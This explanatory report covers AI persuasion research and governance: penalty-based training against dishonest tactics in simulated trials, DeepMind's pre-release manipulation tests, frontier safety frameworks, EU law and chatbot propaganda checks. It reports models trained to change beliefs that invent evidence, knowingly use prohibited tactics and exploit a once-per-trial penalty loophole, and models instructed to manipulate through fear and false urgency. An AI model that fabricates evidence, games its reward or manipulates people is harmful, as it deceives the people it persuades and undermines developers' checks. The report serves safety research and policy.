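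Some companies will want persuasive AI for legitimate purposes, such as sales or health advice. Rewarding a model only for changing beliefs made it invent more evidence, so Wei and colleagues looked for ways to prevent this in the simulated Old Bailey trials. They gave the model guidance defining 31 acceptable tactics and 11 unacceptable ones. They also trained it on 614 examples of clean persuasion before the main training began. Finally, they added a penalty to the reward:

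reward = rise in the juror's belief − 0.3 × number of unacceptable tactics,

leaving aside a small bonus for formatting. A prosecutor that raises the probability of conviction by 80 percentage points with two unacceptable tactics scores 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. An honest one that raises it by 40 points scores 0.4, so honesty pays better.

Guidance and clean examples reduced misconduct at first, but much of the benefit disappeared once the model was trained only to change beliefs. In its written reasoning, the model identified the tactics that the guidance prohibited, but it still used them in its arguments.

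The best results came from combining all three methods and having a stronger model, GPT-5.4-mini, write the clean examples. Unacceptable tactics per trial fell by 72 percent for the smaller model and 60 percent for the larger, while persuasiveness rose by 31 and 49 percent. Training without penalties had raised persuasiveness by about 76 and 132 percent, so the gains were roughly 60 percent smaller with the combined methods, which would matter to a company competing for sales.

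Penalties removed pressure tactics more easily than distortions of the evidence. The formula also penalises each kind of tactic only once per trial, so a model that has invented one piece of evidence can invent more without further penalty. Penalising every invented claim would prevent this. Models taught to recognise inventions became almost perfect at spotting them but used about as many unacceptable tactics as before.

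Inventions were easy to identify in these trials because there was a fixed list of evidence, but political arguments have no such list. The same AI model played the juror and decided which tactics were unacceptable. Honest tactics would not stop a model from arguing for a false conclusion, since the prosecutor sought a conviction in every case. Someone who wants a dishonest persuader will also leave the penalty out.

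### Testing for manipulation before release

Developers can test how a model influences people before they release it. Akbulut and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro this way for Google DeepMind, in nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The experiments covered public policy, investments and food supplements. The control group read slanted cards, while everyone else exchanged at least five rounds of messages with the model, which had a hidden goal. One version of the model had instructions to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear and false urgency, while the other had instructions not to deceive people or invent information.

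In the policy conversations, an AI judge found at least one of eight manipulative tactics in 30.3 percent of replies by the first version and 8.8 percent by the second. But the additional manipulation often achieved nothing:

| Subject | Two AI versions compared with the cards | Manipulative version compared with the other |
|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Both changed more beliefs | No detectable difference |
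| Investments | Both changed more beliefs | Strengthened more existing beliefs, but no detectable difference in flips |
| Supplements | The manipulative version flipped more beliefs; the other strengthened fewer | Flipped more beliefs |

Participants also made small decisions that they believed were real. Both AI versions persuaded more people than the cards did to stake bonus money on their investment strategy. But in the supplement experiments, neither detectably increased people's willingness to spend their bonus on a trial.

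People were less likely to move towards the model's side in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it made them doubt their surroundings or disparaged other people. The researchers didn't assign tactics at random, so the tactics may not have caused these differences. But the results are a reason not to judge a model by its tone, because a filter that removed every appeal to fear could make it more pleasant without making it less persuasive.

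The tests also show that a developer can't rely on results from one country or one subject. Results in India differed from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. The tests did not directly cover false conclusions, because the policies were matters of opinion and the researchers had invented the investment funds and supplements.

### What developers and the EU require

In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how the company manages the most serious risks from its models. OpenAI said it would instead rely on its rules for model behaviour, restrict the use of its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigate misuse. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the removal, as well as an objection from Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, that the new version no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned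 models (those trained further for a particular purpose). The retrained GPT-4o in the conspiracy experiments was a fine-tuned model.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with the EU's code of practice and a Californian law, covers persuasion again under the name "harmful manipulation". This category includes influence operations and election interference. The framework also covers cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, and it defines tiers of increasingly dangerous abilities for those three but not for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

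There is a reasonable case for monitoring use rather than testing in a laboratory, because an influence operation needs accounts, money and an audience, which a company may notice in use but can't observe in a laboratory. However, monitoring works only on people who use the company's own service. The framework's main example of severe harm also doesn't suit persuasion well. This is a single incident that contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and a campaign that misled a million voters might cause neither.

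By contrast, Google DeepMind (2025) added a critical capability level for manipulation to its rules. This is a threshold at which a model could pose a severe risk without further safeguards. In March, Google DeepMind (2026) still described this level as exploratory. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google assesses a new frontier model against such thresholds before the model's first external release. It may still release a model that reaches one if safeguards reduce the remaining risk enough.

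When Google decides whether to release a model, it may consider whether other public models are just as capable and have few safeguards. This makes sense for one company, because if such models exist, holding back its own would prevent little harm. But if every developer reasons this way, each can justify a release by pointing to the others' models. Most of the models in the conspiracy experiments could have been used to justify a release in this way.

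Akbulut and colleagues explain that Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans subliminal techniques and the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities only if they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. The voluntary code of practice also defines harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes. A shift of a few points in one person's opinion would hardly count as significant harm, even if the same shift in millions of people could change an election.

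### Compared with the checks on broadcasting

Broadcast propaganda faces checks that don't need the propagandist's cooperation, such as public rebuttal and the archives of political adverts that some large platforms keep. Private AI conversations weaken most of these checks:

| Check | Broadcast message | Private AI conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Public rebuttal | Opponents can see what the audience saw | Opponents see only leaks and their own test chats |
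| Archive | Stores the advert itself | Would need the chatbot's instructions and a way to test it |
| Named sponsor | EU law requires one on political adverts | The AI Act's chatbot label need not name one |
| Refusal by a supplier | A channel or platform can reject the advert | The model can refuse, unless the operator retrains it or switches |
| Correction | Reaches some of the audience | Could reach each person misled, if the host cooperates |

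A campaign may use one set of instructions for 100,000 different conversations, which makes an archive for chatbots more feasible than it sounds. Regulators could require campaigns to file those instructions and let journalists talk with a copy of the chatbot. The British disclosure experiment suggests that people care about such instructions when they see them.

A covert foreign operation would not file disclosures about its chatbot, just as it would not register its adverts. Exposing the chatbot would require a leaked conversation or logs from the company hosting the model.
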